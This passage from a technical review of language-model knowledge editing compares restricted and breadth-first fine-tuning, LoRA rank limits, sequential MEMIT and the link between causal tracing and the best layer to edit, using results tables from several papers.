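In case A, freezing gains nothing. If an experimenter kept the learning rate at 0.10 and trained only the middle block, the Louvre loss would rise by 0.15 instead of 0.50, but the edit loss would fall by only 0.3, so the edit would be weaker in the same proportion. The experimenter might still mistakenly conclude that freezing had protected the fact. In case B, freezing helps if only the middle block is trained and hurts if only the late block is trained.

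The last column shows why limiting the number of weights that change is different from limiting the size of the change. When fewer weights produce the edit, each has to move further, and the total length of the change increases. If freezing helps at equal edit strength, then to first order the reason must be that the remaining block has a better ratio, which depends on where the block is in the model.

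### What the one-step account leaves out

The example treats one step as the whole edit and follows a single old fact. Zhu and colleagues point out that the first-order effects should roughly cancel across all old facts, because training has already brought the model near a minimum of the loss on those facts. Some facts get a little worse and others a little better. The average damage then comes from second-order terms, which grow with the square of the weight change.

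If the loss on old facts curved equally in every direction, freezing would do more damage, because damage would be proportional to the squared length in the table: 0.10 for all three blocks, 0.33 for the middle one alone and 1.00 for the late one alone. Real models are far more sensitive to changes in some weights than in others, so freezing the sensitive weights could still help. Zhu and colleagues tried a limit based on Fisher information, an estimate of how much each weight matters to the model's predictions, but found it no better than the uniform bound. *FisherEdit* (2026) also uses Fisher information, for long sequences of edits, and penalizes changes to sensitive weights more heavily.

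A first-order model also describes only small changes, and losing a fact takes a large one. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested this on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In some runs they taught a model 256 CounterFact edits while tracking 64 true facts about other subjects. They made small changes to the weights and predicted how each fact's margin, the lead of the right answer over its strongest rival, would shift. The predictions correlated with the measured shifts at 0.974 or better, but all five forecasts of forgetting that they built on the first-order model failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, losing a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the first-order model. The sums above therefore help explain which facts a step pushes on, but they are a poor way to predict how many an edit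 will destroy.

Comparisons of restricted and unrestricted fine-tuning also depend on when training stops. Training to a fixed loss, as Meng and colleagues did, makes the edits roughly equal in strength on the training prompt. If training instead runs for a fixed number of steps, the restricted model may have learned less.

Adam changes the sums themselves. It divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, so if the gradient keeps the same sign, the weight moves by about η per step however small that gradient is. The two changes become

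ΔL ≈ −η · Σ |gᵢ| and ΔM ≈ −η · Σ sign(gᵢ)·hᵢ

A weight that barely matters to the edit now changes as much as one that matters a lot, and it can do just as much harm. Freezing such weights therefore helps, for a reason unrelated to where the model stores the edited fact.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that the choice of weights to freeze mattered much more than their number. They continued training language models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much the models forgot. A model's output matrix has a row for each token. Rows for tokens that never appear in the new text get tiny gradients that all push the same way, and Adam turns these into full-sized steps. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five model settings without reducing what the models learned. Freezing an equal number of weights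 in the body of the model removed at most 12.3%. This is indirect evidence about fact editing, because learning a language is a much bigger change than editing a fact, and most restricted edits freeze the output matrix anyway.

### Testing the three limits separately

Experiments by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, come close to separating number, size and overlap. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those facts peaked at about 93% early in training, then fell as the model learned the new ones. They repeated the run, letting different parts of every layer change.

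| Trained in every layer | New facts learned (%) | Accuracy on other known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Down-projection | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| Gate and up-projection | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| Whole MLP | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Everything | 94.6 | 78.0 |

The bottom two rows look like case A. With all the attention weights frozen, the model learned and forgot about as many facts as it did without freezing. Attention-only training seems to protect old facts, but it taught the model almost no new ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that freezing reduces forgetting here only by reducing how much the model learns.

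That conclusion holds for one learning rate. They didn't train the down-projections harder until the model had learned as many facts as in the full run, so the table doesn't show the damage at equal strength. Having too few free weights can't explain the 8.6%, since Yang, Tang and colleagues made thousands of reliable edits by training a single matrix in a larger Qwen model.

To test overlap, the researchers invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the assignments for both kinds, but accuracy on old facts dropped by 39 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 with a million codes. The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces with code fragments. At 10,000 facts, the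 drops were 10.3 points for full names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the intermediate ones, and 2.1 for codes. This order matched how closely the model's internal representations of the untrained names resembled those of real cities. So the number of facts written into the model mattered little unless the new subjects resembled old ones.

Limiting the size of weight changes worked poorly. A penalty on the distance from an earlier copy of the weights left old-fact accuracy at 80.9%, against 78.0% with no penalty. A Fisher-weighted penalty reached 82.6%, and making it stronger raised this to 86.9% but cut the new facts learned from 94.8% to 44.4%. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities worked better, keeping old-fact accuracy at 90.8% while the model learned 93.4% of the new facts. The distance the weights move is evidently only a rough predictor of how much accuracy on old facts falls.

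This seems to conflict with the BERT results, where a bound raised accuracy on other facts from 1.12% to 43.40%. The difference probably comes from the training data. Zhu and colleagues trained only on the changed facts, which can make a model drift very far without a bound. Kaplan and colleagues mixed in as many known facts as new ones, which already limits drift, so a bound had less to prevent.

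FT-L's weak paraphrase scores recur in the diffusion model LLaDA. Park and Jo tried a range of constraint strengths and used the best, but the fine-tuned edits still generalized to paraphrases much less well than MEMIT's at about the same specificity. Paraphrase generalization and interference both depend on overlap, so limiting the size of the change probably reduces both.

### Restricting the rank of the change

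Another way to restrict an edit is to limit its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change a weight matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the matrix and trains a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank can't exceed a chosen number r. For a 256 × 1,024 matrix, rank 32 means training 40,960 weights instead of 262,144. LoRA doesn't limit how large the correction can become.

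Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, tested this on a model whose training facts were all known. They generated artificial triples for 120,000 subjects, each with six relations and 400 possible objects per relation, and trained a six-block model with 31 million weights on them to 95.38% accuracy. They then edited facts by fine-tuning on a mixture of changed and unchanged triples, at ranks from 32 to 128 and at the full rank of 256.

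For a single edit, or for ten edits that changed the same old object to the same new one, rank 32 was enough and the rest of the model's knowledge stayed largely intact. Ten different edits needed rank 64 or more, and raising the rank further lowered accuracy on everything else. The best setting was therefore the smallest rank at which the edits succeeded. However, rank 128 and full rank worked best for making the model forget a whole relation by giving every subject the same object, though accuracy on other facts still fell to between 70% and 80%.

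A low rank had another advantage in a second dataset, where one relation always determined another. The researchers trained the model to forget only the first relation. Much of the forgetting carried over to the second at low rank, but almost none did at full rank. This suggests that the extra freedom let the model change its answer to one question while leaving the underlying information in place.

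Restricting the number of blocks gave mixed results. With full-rank training, the MLP or attention of a single block was enough to make either one edit or ten. Training fewer blocks generally preserved more of the other facts when making one edit, but with ten edits, adding blocks tended to help, especially the last block and the MLP of the first. The two ends of the network also did best in BERT. An edit generally needed several blocks at rank 32 but only one at rank 64, so block count and rank could partly substitute for each other.

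The researchers also measured how many directions full-rank training had used. A single edit used fewer than 40 of 256, even though training did not limit the rank. Ten edits used far more when every block was trained, and restricting the blocks reduced the number, in some cases by a factor of ten. But the measured rank was a poor predictor of the LoRA rank that worked.

These results come from a tiny model on tables of made-up facts, and a low rank doesn't reliably prevent damage elsewhere. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, and LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA did slightly better than full training when both had learned the same amount, and that it did better at rank 64 than at rank 16.

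If low overlap between prompts' representations protects other facts, some layers will be better to train than others even under the same bound, because layers differ in how similar two prompts' representations are when they reach them. The best layer to train could then be one that doesn't store the fact at all. A sweep over layers in current models can show that some are better to train, but it can't by itself show whether the reason is low overlap or storage. An experiment that separates the two has to measure the overlap at each layer and check whether traced layers still do better than untraced ones with the same overlap, at equal edit strength.

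## The view that the training procedure matters more than the place

Restricted fine-tuning got its poor reputation mostly from papers that used it as a baseline for other methods. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (September 2025; ICLR 2026), Yang and colleagues argue that those papers trained the baseline with the wrong pipeline and so drew the wrong conclusion about it.

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) had already defended ordinary fine-tuning in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, arguing that it is simple, works with any architecture and improves when the training data includes paraphrases. To diagnose the problems with existing fine-tuning editors, Yang and colleagues examined the code and found that it departed from normal practice in what the loss covered and the order in which the model saw the edits.

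### What FT-L and FT-M train on

Both baselines train one layer's MLP, usually in a layer borrowed from a method such as ROME. Write the new answer as a sequence of tokens o₁ to oₘ. FT-M minimizes

−[log P(o₁ | prompt) + log P(o₂ | prompt, o₁) + … + log P(oₘ | prompt, o₁ … oₘ₋₁)]

This is the standard fine-tuning loss with the prompt's tokens left out. FT-L limits how far each weight may move and, in the common implementation that Yang and colleagues describe, keeps only the loss term for the last token of the answer. For a one-token answer such as "Rome", the two losses are identical. For "Rome, Italy", FT-L trains the model only to write "Italy" after "Rome,", which it could probably do already, and nothing in the loss makes "Rome" more likely than "Paris".

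The end-of-answer marker that Yang and colleagues add to every target may make this worse. If the marker counts as the last token, FT-L trains the model only on when to end its answer.

The 2024 survey's version has a different fault. It uses one position to predict the whole answer, and because the probabilities at a position sum to 1, "Rome", the comma and "Italy" would compete with each other. With either loss, the model is unlikely to generate an answer of several tokens in full.

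Papers still use the label FT-L for different procedures. *DynEdit* (2026) defines it as LoRA applied to the last layer or a small subset of parameters, and *FABLE* (2026) as training designated layers with the ordinary next-token loss. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning a limited set of layers for each edit request. Readers therefore can't conclude much about restricted fine-tuning from a low FT-L score without knowing which loss and layer produced it.

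### Depth-first and breadth-first training

Editing researchers usually assume that requests arrive one at a time, so they train depth-first: they repeat gradient steps on one edit until the model has memorized it, then move to the next and never return. Nearly everyone outside model editing trains breadth-first, which here means passing over the whole set of edits many times and taking a small step on each.

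An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose two edits share one trainable matrix, whose output is a single number. Their input vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. Edit A must raise the output for its input by 1, and edit B must lower the output for its own input by 1.

Gradient descent on A moves A's output to 1 and also raises B's to 0.6. Training on B must then lower B's output by 1.6, to −1, which lowers A's output by 60% as much, or 0.96. A's output ends at 0.04, so the edit to A is almost gone.

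Repeatedly training on A and then B finds weights that satisfy both edits. A is at 0.65 after the second pass, 0.88 after the third and 0.98 after the fifth, while B is correct after each pass. Depth-first training stops after the first pass.

### The controlled comparison

Yang and colleagues trained four fine-tuning editors both ways, with a batch size of 1 and the other settings unchanged. The editors were FT-L, FT-M and two versions of LoRA. AdaLoRA gives more important weight matrices a higher rank, and RoseLoRA forces the correction to be sparse, so that only a few weights change. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B on zsRE, where the unedited model's general capability is 57.26.

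| Method | Reliability, depth-first | Reliability, breadth-first | Paraphrases, depth-first | Paraphrases, breadth-first | Capability, depth-first | Capability, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 14.96 | 23.47 |
| FT-M | 75.30 | 99.70 | 67.20 | 91.80 | 28.30 | 39.30 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.80 | 90.50 | 3.30 | 69.70 | 44.81 | 49.89 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 57.13 | 57.38 |

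FT-M's reliability rose even more in the other two models, from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral-7B and from 58.7% to 99.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both runs trained the same weights, so their location can't explain the difference.

FT-L failed in both orders, as expected from its loss. It also cut general capability to 15, despite its bound on weight changes. RoseLoRA preserved capability almost perfectly because it changed almost nothing. Its best reliability across three models and two datasets was 4.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low reliability to its tight limit on trainable parameters. A learning rate or number of steps unsuited to such a sparse update could also be the cause, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

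To see whether later edits overwrote earlier ones, the researchers split 1,000 zsRE edits at random into five shards and tracked FT-M's success rate on each. In depth-first training, the success rate on each shard started high, then fell as the model learned later shards. In breadth-first training, the success rates on all five shards rose together and ended near 100%.

The order of training did not restore general capability. In Llama, it was still 18 points below the unedited model's. In Mistral, it fell slightly, from 18.14 to 15.64, compared with 44.82 before editing. Yang and colleagues suspected that the batch size was the cause, because a gradient computed from a single fact is noisy. When they averaged gradients over larger batches, FT-M's capability rose substantially and overtook AdaLoRA's. Paraphrase generalization fell a little for FT-M and more for AdaLoRA.

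Larger batches may help by limiting how far the weights move, as well as by reducing noise. One pass over 1,000 edits takes 1,000 optimizer steps at a batch size of 1 and only 20 at a batch size of 50. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so with the same learning rate and number of passes, the weights can't move as far with larger batches. If this explains some of the improvement, it would support the view that small changes do less damage, and the loss on paraphrases would fit that too. Measuring the size of the weight change at each batch size would help tell the two explanations apart.

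### LocFT-BF against six other editors

Yang and colleagues built LocFT-BF, short for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline, from these repairs. It uses the full-answer loss, repeated passes and mini-batches, and it trains one location per model, which they chose by a sweep over layers and modules. They trained the down-projection in layer 22 for Llama, the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral.

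Yang and colleagues compared LocFT-BF with six editors on 3,000 edits each from zsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, a collection of real facts from Wikipedia. Three of the editors were MEMIT, RECT and AlphaEdit. Of the others, WISE keeps edits in a separate side memory, RLEdit trains a second network to produce the updates, and UltraEdit computes each update in one step from a hidden state and its gradient. The table shows one of LocFT-BF's best cases and its worst, with reliability, paraphrase generalization and general capability in that order. Yang and colleagues give no capability score for WISE.

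| Method | Llama-3-8B on zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | capability 57.26 | capability 58.52 |
| MEMIT | 26.23 / 23.30 / 25.67 | 68.37 / 40.90 / 44.00 |
| RECT | 0.03 / 0.03 / 14.98 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 14.81 |
| WISE | 4.17 / 3.50 / – | 20.17 / 10.20 / – |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50 / 40.57 / 54.71 | 32.17 / 18.10 / 17.46 |
| RLEdit | 66.67 / 59.40 / 57.41 | 44.33 / 18.90 / 58.48 |
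| UltraEdit | 34.93 / 22.67 / 55.93 | 41.33 / 15.33 / 59.01 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97 / 75.83 / 57.04 | 99.73 / 11.77 / 58.53 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, never below 98.8%, and led the second-best method by 33.72 points on average. It took well under a second per edit in most cases, while MEMIT, RECT and AlphaEdit took about 9 to 30 seconds. The sweep that chose its locations used 1,000 zsRE edits, so its zsRE scores may be slightly inflated. Its lead in reliability was also largest on zsRE, at about 45 points on average, against 26 on CounterFact and 30 on WikiBigEdit. But its own reliability was about 99% on all three datasets, so its lead varied because the other methods' scores did.

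LocFT-BF was weakest on paraphrases, where it had the best score in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. It lost on CounterFact in Llama (33.23% against MEMIT's 48.47%) and Qwen, and narrowly on WikiBigEdit in Qwen. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train with random prefixes like those in CounterFact's paraphrases, and when LocFT-BF did too, it scored higher than both methods in all three models.

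A second implementation casts more doubt on the 11.77%. The same team rebuilt LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory, a common fine-tuning library, and Qwen's paraphrase score rose to 41.80% without any prefixes. They suspect low-level differences, such as averaging the loss over tokens instead of over examples. If such a small detail can move the score by 30 points, small gaps between editors tested in different codebases are weak evidence that one editor is better.

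Yang and colleagues also tested LocFT-BF at larger scales, increasing the number of zsRE edits from 3,000 to 100,000 in Llama and Qwen. They compared it with RLEdit and UltraEdit, the only other methods they judged to have preserved capability at 3,000 edits. LocFT-BF stayed near 100% reliability and preserved the models' general capability, though paraphrase generalization declined. Models edited with the other two methods lost capability sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

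They then made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. They trained either layer 6 again or the layer at the same relative depth (layer 19 of 80 in the largest model), without repeating the sweep for each model. Reliability was at least 98.6% at every size, while paraphrase generalization fell from 83.4% in the smallest model to between 65% and 70% in the two largest. After 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-weight model, reliability was 99.80% and paraphrase generalization was 57.60%. Its general capability score fell from 64.84 before editing to 62.54.

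### Edits that arrive one at a time

Breadth-first training needs all the edits at once. Yang and colleagues call their benchmark lifelong editing, but LocFT-BF revisits each of the 3,000 facts many times, while competing methods such as MEMIT edit them in sequence. This advantage could explain part of LocFT-BF's lead.

They reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one by one. When edits do, an editor can buffer new facts until there are enough to train on, or retrain on everything accumulated.

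Total training time depends on how long new facts can wait to be added. At the reported speed of 0.27 seconds per edit, one run over 3,000 zsRE edits in Llama takes about 14 minutes. If those facts arrived over time, retraining from the original weights on all facts so far would take about three and a half hours in total if done after every 100 new facts, but two weeks if done after every fact. Cumulative retraining is therefore practical for weekly or even hourly updates, but a fact that must change immediately needs some other method.

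Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, provide the best outside test of how much it matters whether edits are made one at a time or together. They gave Llama-3-8B 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000. Batch versions, which solve for all the edits together, still worked at 10,000.

They then removed the difference by keeping running sums. MEMIT's solution for a set of edits has the form W = W₀ + B·A⁻¹, where W₀ is the original matrix. A sums the outer products of the keys, including those of old facts to preserve, and B pairs each new key with the output change its edit requires. Each new edit adds one term to A and one to B, so the result equals the batch solution at every step. This holds only if the keys and required changes come from the original model and each edited layer has its own objective.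 After 6,000 single zsRE edits, this version of MEMIT had 97.7% success and 94.7% on paraphrases. The success score measures only whether the target has the highest probability, so it isn't comparable with LocFT-BF's free-generation scores.

The result both weakens and supports Yang and colleagues' case. Much of LocFT-BF's lead over MEMIT and AlphaEdit probably comes from handling the edits together, and might shrink against a rival that did the same. But Liu and colleagues edited the same layers in every version, so their experiment also shows that the procedure can determine whether editing succeeds at a fixed place. Fine-tuning has to go back to the old examples because it has no equivalent of A and B, which summarize past edits in a fixed amount of memory.

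*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* includes a similar comparison for an editor that rescales each new value vector to a fixed length. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5, reliability was 72.15% with one fact per step and 98.48% with 500 facts per step, and paraphrase generalization rose from 60.09% to 91.00%. In Llama, editing 500 facts per step instead of one raised reliability by only one point, so the harm from editing one fact at a time varies a good deal between models.

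Other groups confirm that strictly sequential fine-tuning works badly, and their results are worse than those of Yang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained, merged and replaced a rank-8 LoRA correction for each edit, and after 300 edits every score was zero in all three models they tried. Specificity was also zero, which suggests that the models had collapsed rather than just forgotten the edits.

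Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*, ran FT-M on 1,000 zsRE edits, one at a time, and measured 16.6% reliability in Llama and 5.6% in Qwen. Yang and colleagues' depth-first figure for Llama was 75.3%. Li and colleagues let the model stop by itself and used another language model as the judge, so the gap between the Llama results may come largely from answers that start correctly but continue for too long.

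Another result from these experiments complicates the idea that later edits overwrite earlier ones. After FT-M, Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, which sampled whole answers to the edited questions and rewarded correct, clean ones. Reliability in Llama rose from 16.6% to 62.9%. The same reinforcement learning on an unedited model raised it only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so it could not have taught most of the facts from nothing. Many edits that seemed lost must have left a trace in the weights that did not show in the model's answers.

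Papers from 2026 do not agree on a corrected baseline. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) still calls ordinary fine-tuning unsuitable for direct use in editing because it causes forgetting. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* gives a stronger reason for caution. Its one-layer training beat the untuned model on all three specialist question sets but scored below ordinary fine-tuning on each. That test measured how much domain knowledge a model absorbed, and a tight restriction is a greater handicap for that than for replacing single answers.

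### Whether the place stops mattering

Yang and colleagues found that, with breadth-first training, almost any module in any layer could learn the new facts. They present this as a challenge to localized storage, but it is weak evidence because a model can learn a new fact in a layer that never stored the old one. In the same sweep, paraphrase generalization and general capability did vary with location, and LocFT-BF uses that variation to choose where to train.

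A bad training procedure can make the place of an edit seem to matter less or more than it does. FT-L hides the effect of place because it scores zero everywhere, so no layer can look better than another. Depth-first training can exaggerate the effect. In the two-edit example, reducing the overlap from 0.6 to 0.1 leaves edit A at 0.89 after the first pass instead of 0.04. An experimenter who compared two layers with those overlaps would conclude that the choice of layer decides whether an edit survives.

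With enough training passes, both layers would hold both edits. The high-overlap layer would still need a weight change with about 1.5 times the norm, which could do more damage to the model's other behavior. With better training, the choice of layer would therefore matter for side effects rather than for reliability.

The experiments on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fit this pattern. Moving from the same absolute layers to the same relative depth raised RLEdit's reliability from 8.9% to 30.5% and UltraEdit's from 12.5% to 34.2%. LocFT-BF scored 99.0% at the same absolute layers and 99.5% at the same relative depth.

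It is unclear how much of the gain in general capability comes from place. Llama scored 39.30 after its zsRE edits with FT-M, trained breadth-first at a batch size of 1, and 57.04 after 3,000 edits with LocFT-BF, but the two runs differed in both batch size and trained layer. Running depth-first and breadth-first training at both the borrowed layer and the chosen one, with the same batch size, would separate the effect of order from that of place.

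Restricting which weights are trained can still help when the training procedure is good. Yang and colleagues also used LlamaFactory to train all the weights on the 3,000 zsRE edits, and paraphrase generalization was higher than with LocFT-BF in all three models. General capability fell to 40.44 in Llama and 16.07 in Mistral, but in Qwen it was 59.05, slightly above the unedited 58.52. For Qwen, restricting the weights lowered paraphrase generalization by 9 points and raised capability by less than 2. The damage to Llama and Mistral might be avoidable, since LocFT-BF was tuned with a search over every layer and full training would need an equally careful search over learning rates to rule that out.

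## Does the place where a fact is found predict the best layer to train?

If a model stores each fact in a particular place, the layer where tracing locates a fact should also be the best layer to edit for that fact. Meng and colleagues found that the tracing effect, averaged over many facts, peaked in the middle layers, as did ROME's average scores. Two averages can peak together even if no single fact follows the pattern, so Hase and colleagues tested the link one fact at a time.

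### 652 facts at nine layers

They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and about a tenth of CounterFact. Tracing only makes sense for facts that the model knows, so they kept the 652 that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they traced the MLP outputs, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. A layer's tracing effect was the largest share of the lost probability that restoration there recovered at any single token. For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, including some that peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

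They then edited every fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They used ROME, MEMIT spread over five adjacent layers, and Zhu and colleagues' bounded fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers.

Each edit supplies one data point, consisting of a fact, a layer, the fact's tracing effect at that layer and the score of the edit made there. The researchers fitted three regressions to these points:

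1. **Layer alone.** The prediction is the average score of all edits at that layer.
2. **Tracing alone.** The prediction is a straight line in the tracing effect, whatever the layer.
3. **Both.** Each layer gets its own line in the tracing effect.

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for. If tracing helps choose a layer for a particular fact, the third regression should have a clearly higher R² than the first. The table gives R² in percent for two of the four editors.

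| Editor | Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Reliability | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| ROME | Paraphrase generalization | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| ROME | Specificity | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | Reliability | 75.6 | 6.2 | 75.8 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | Paraphrase generalization | 6.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | Specificity | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

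Once the layer was known, adding the tracing results improved the prediction of ROME's reliability by 0.1 points. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Layer choice explains 94.7% of the variation in ROME's reliability, but almost all of that variation is the gap between layer 28, the last layer tested, and the rest. Average reliability was above 96% at every other layer. If one layer in nine always failed and the others always succeeded, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.31, and the published error figures imply about 0.32. The 94.7% therefore doesn't mean that choosing between layers 5 and 17 matters much for ROME's reliability, and it leaves little variation for tracing results to explain.

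Fine-tuning is a fairer test of tracing because the layer left more of the variation in reliability unexplained. The layer accounted for about three quarters of the variation, and tracing accounted for 0.2 of the remaining 24.4 percentage points.

The rows for paraphrases and specificity matter more for the storage view, since almost any layer can learn a one-word answer. Tracing predicted almost nothing there either. The choice of layer also explained little, accounting for 6.1% of the variation in fine-tuning's paraphrase scores and 0.5% in its specificity. Most of the variation came from differences between facts and prompts. Training a good layer may still raise the average score, but the layer is a poor predictor of how one particular edit will turn out.

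The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways:

- They used zsRE in place of CounterFact, and GPT-2 XL in place of GPT-J.
- They traced with a window of ten layers, and at the last subject token only.
- They located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much probability the right answer lost.
- They looked only at the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, where an edit at the right layer ought to have the best chance of beating the others.

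Tracing's contribution stayed negligible every time. For the 74 concentrated facts, it raised the R² for ROME from 92.7% to 92.9%.

### Five versions of the editing task

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test of tracing, since knowing where "Paris" is stored could be more useful for deleting it than for writing "Rome". Hase and colleagues therefore defined four more tasks, each closer to tracing in some respect. The last column gives the largest increase over the layer-only R² for reliability that tracing produced with any of the four editors.

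| Task | Prompt | Training goal | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Raise P(Rome) | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Raise the probability of the model's answer to the noised prompt | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Lower P(Paris) | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Raise P(Paris) | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Subject hidden by noise | Raise P(Paris) | 3.2 |

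Fact forcing showed the clearest link, mainly with fine-tuning. Tracing added 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 for fine-tuning five, but less than one point for ROME and MEMIT.

Comparing the tasks points to noise in the prompt as the reason tracing results are related to success at fact forcing. Fact amplification has the same goal but uses the normal prompt, and tracing added little to predictions of editing success on that task. Whether an edit raised or lowered the probability of the true answer also made little difference. Tracing measures how well a clean vector at some layer restores the answer to a prompt with a corrupted subject, and fact forcing trains a layer to produce the answer from the same kind of prompt.

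However, no one needs to edit a model to answer prompts with a scrambled subject. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's tracing result.

### How an edit can work where the fact isn't stored

The researchers' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the token's vector, so an edit in one layer can override what several earlier or later layers contribute. This puzzled the researchers, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

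*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a layer can receive information about a subject without using it. In GPT-2 models, an MLP expands each token's vector to four times its length, so the down-projection back to the original length must discard at least three quarters of the directions in the expanded vector. Some of these discarded directions may still distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum.

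A tiny network adapted from that paper shows how an edit can use such information. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and adds them up using output weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. The first number equals the input but doesn't affect the output, because its weight is 0. Changing that weight to 1 doubles the output, so the edit works through a part of the network that previously had no effect.

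The paper tested the idea on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. It copied MLP activations from a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in", but only along a single direction optimized to change the answer. This often made the model give the other landmark's answer. The effect disappeared without the part of the direction that the down-projection discards, and copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. So an intervention could make these layers carry the difference between the two answers, although they didn't normally carry it. The paper also shows that ROME's weight change is approximately equivalent to such an intervention, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers.

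In a separate task, where the model chooses which of two names should end a sentence, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction that changed the answer. A random matrix stores no knowledge, so changing the answer by intervening at a layer is poor evidence that the layer stored any.

Fine-tuning a down-projection can probably use the same route, because the updates depend on the whole expanded vector, including the part that the original matrix discarded. In Llama-3-8B, that part makes up at least 10,240 of the vector's 14,336 dimensions.

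### Three meanings of "localized"

People on both sides of this dispute use "localized" for three different claims:

- **Representational localization** means that a researcher can read the fact from a small part of the model's activations. For example, a simple classifier might recover "Paris" from the vectors at one layer.
- **Causal localization** means that intervening on a small part of the model changes whether it gives the answer. Causal tracing tests this.
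- **Editable localization** means that changing the weights in one region rewrites the fact better, or with less damage, than an equally large change elsewhere.

The layer where a fact is found is not necessarily the best one to train. A classifier can recover information that the model never uses. An MLP that helps recall a fact can be a bad place to train if many other prompts rely on the same weights. An edit can also work through a pathway that played no part in recall.

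Meng and colleagues used causal evidence from tracing to choose where to edit. The regressions show that choosing edit locations this way fails for individual facts in GPT-J. They don't show that the tracing result is wrong, and Hase and colleagues say that researchers have learned something about recall from tracing. Yang and colleagues instead drew a conclusion about storage from evidence about editing.

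Tracing could correctly identify middle-layer MLPs as the place where a model recalls the Eiffel Tower's location, yet give no guidance on which layers to train. The disagreement is over whether causal evidence helps in choosing the weights to train. How much it helps may depend on whether the choice is for a single fact or for a whole model.

### How far the negative result reaches

The 2023 experiments used only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which are small and old by current standards. All the prompts were short English statements or questions about one fact. All the localization methods disturbed or restored activations, and all the edits changed MLPs. The researchers tuned the fine-tuning bound at layer 6 of GPT-J and, as far as the published settings show, kept it for the other layers. Some of the differences between layers may therefore come from using a bound chosen for layer 6.

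The result may differ for rules. Different forms of a rule trace to different layers, so the editor in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* chooses which layers to change based on the form.

Tracing one fact is also a noisy measurement. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 16, 12 and 20 with three different wordings, and rewording the Space Needle prompt moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. This noise partly defends the storage view, because noise in a predictor weakens its correlation with everything else. Facts might have definite locations that tracing with a single prompt measures badly. But an editor would still need a better measurement before using a fact's location to choose a layer.

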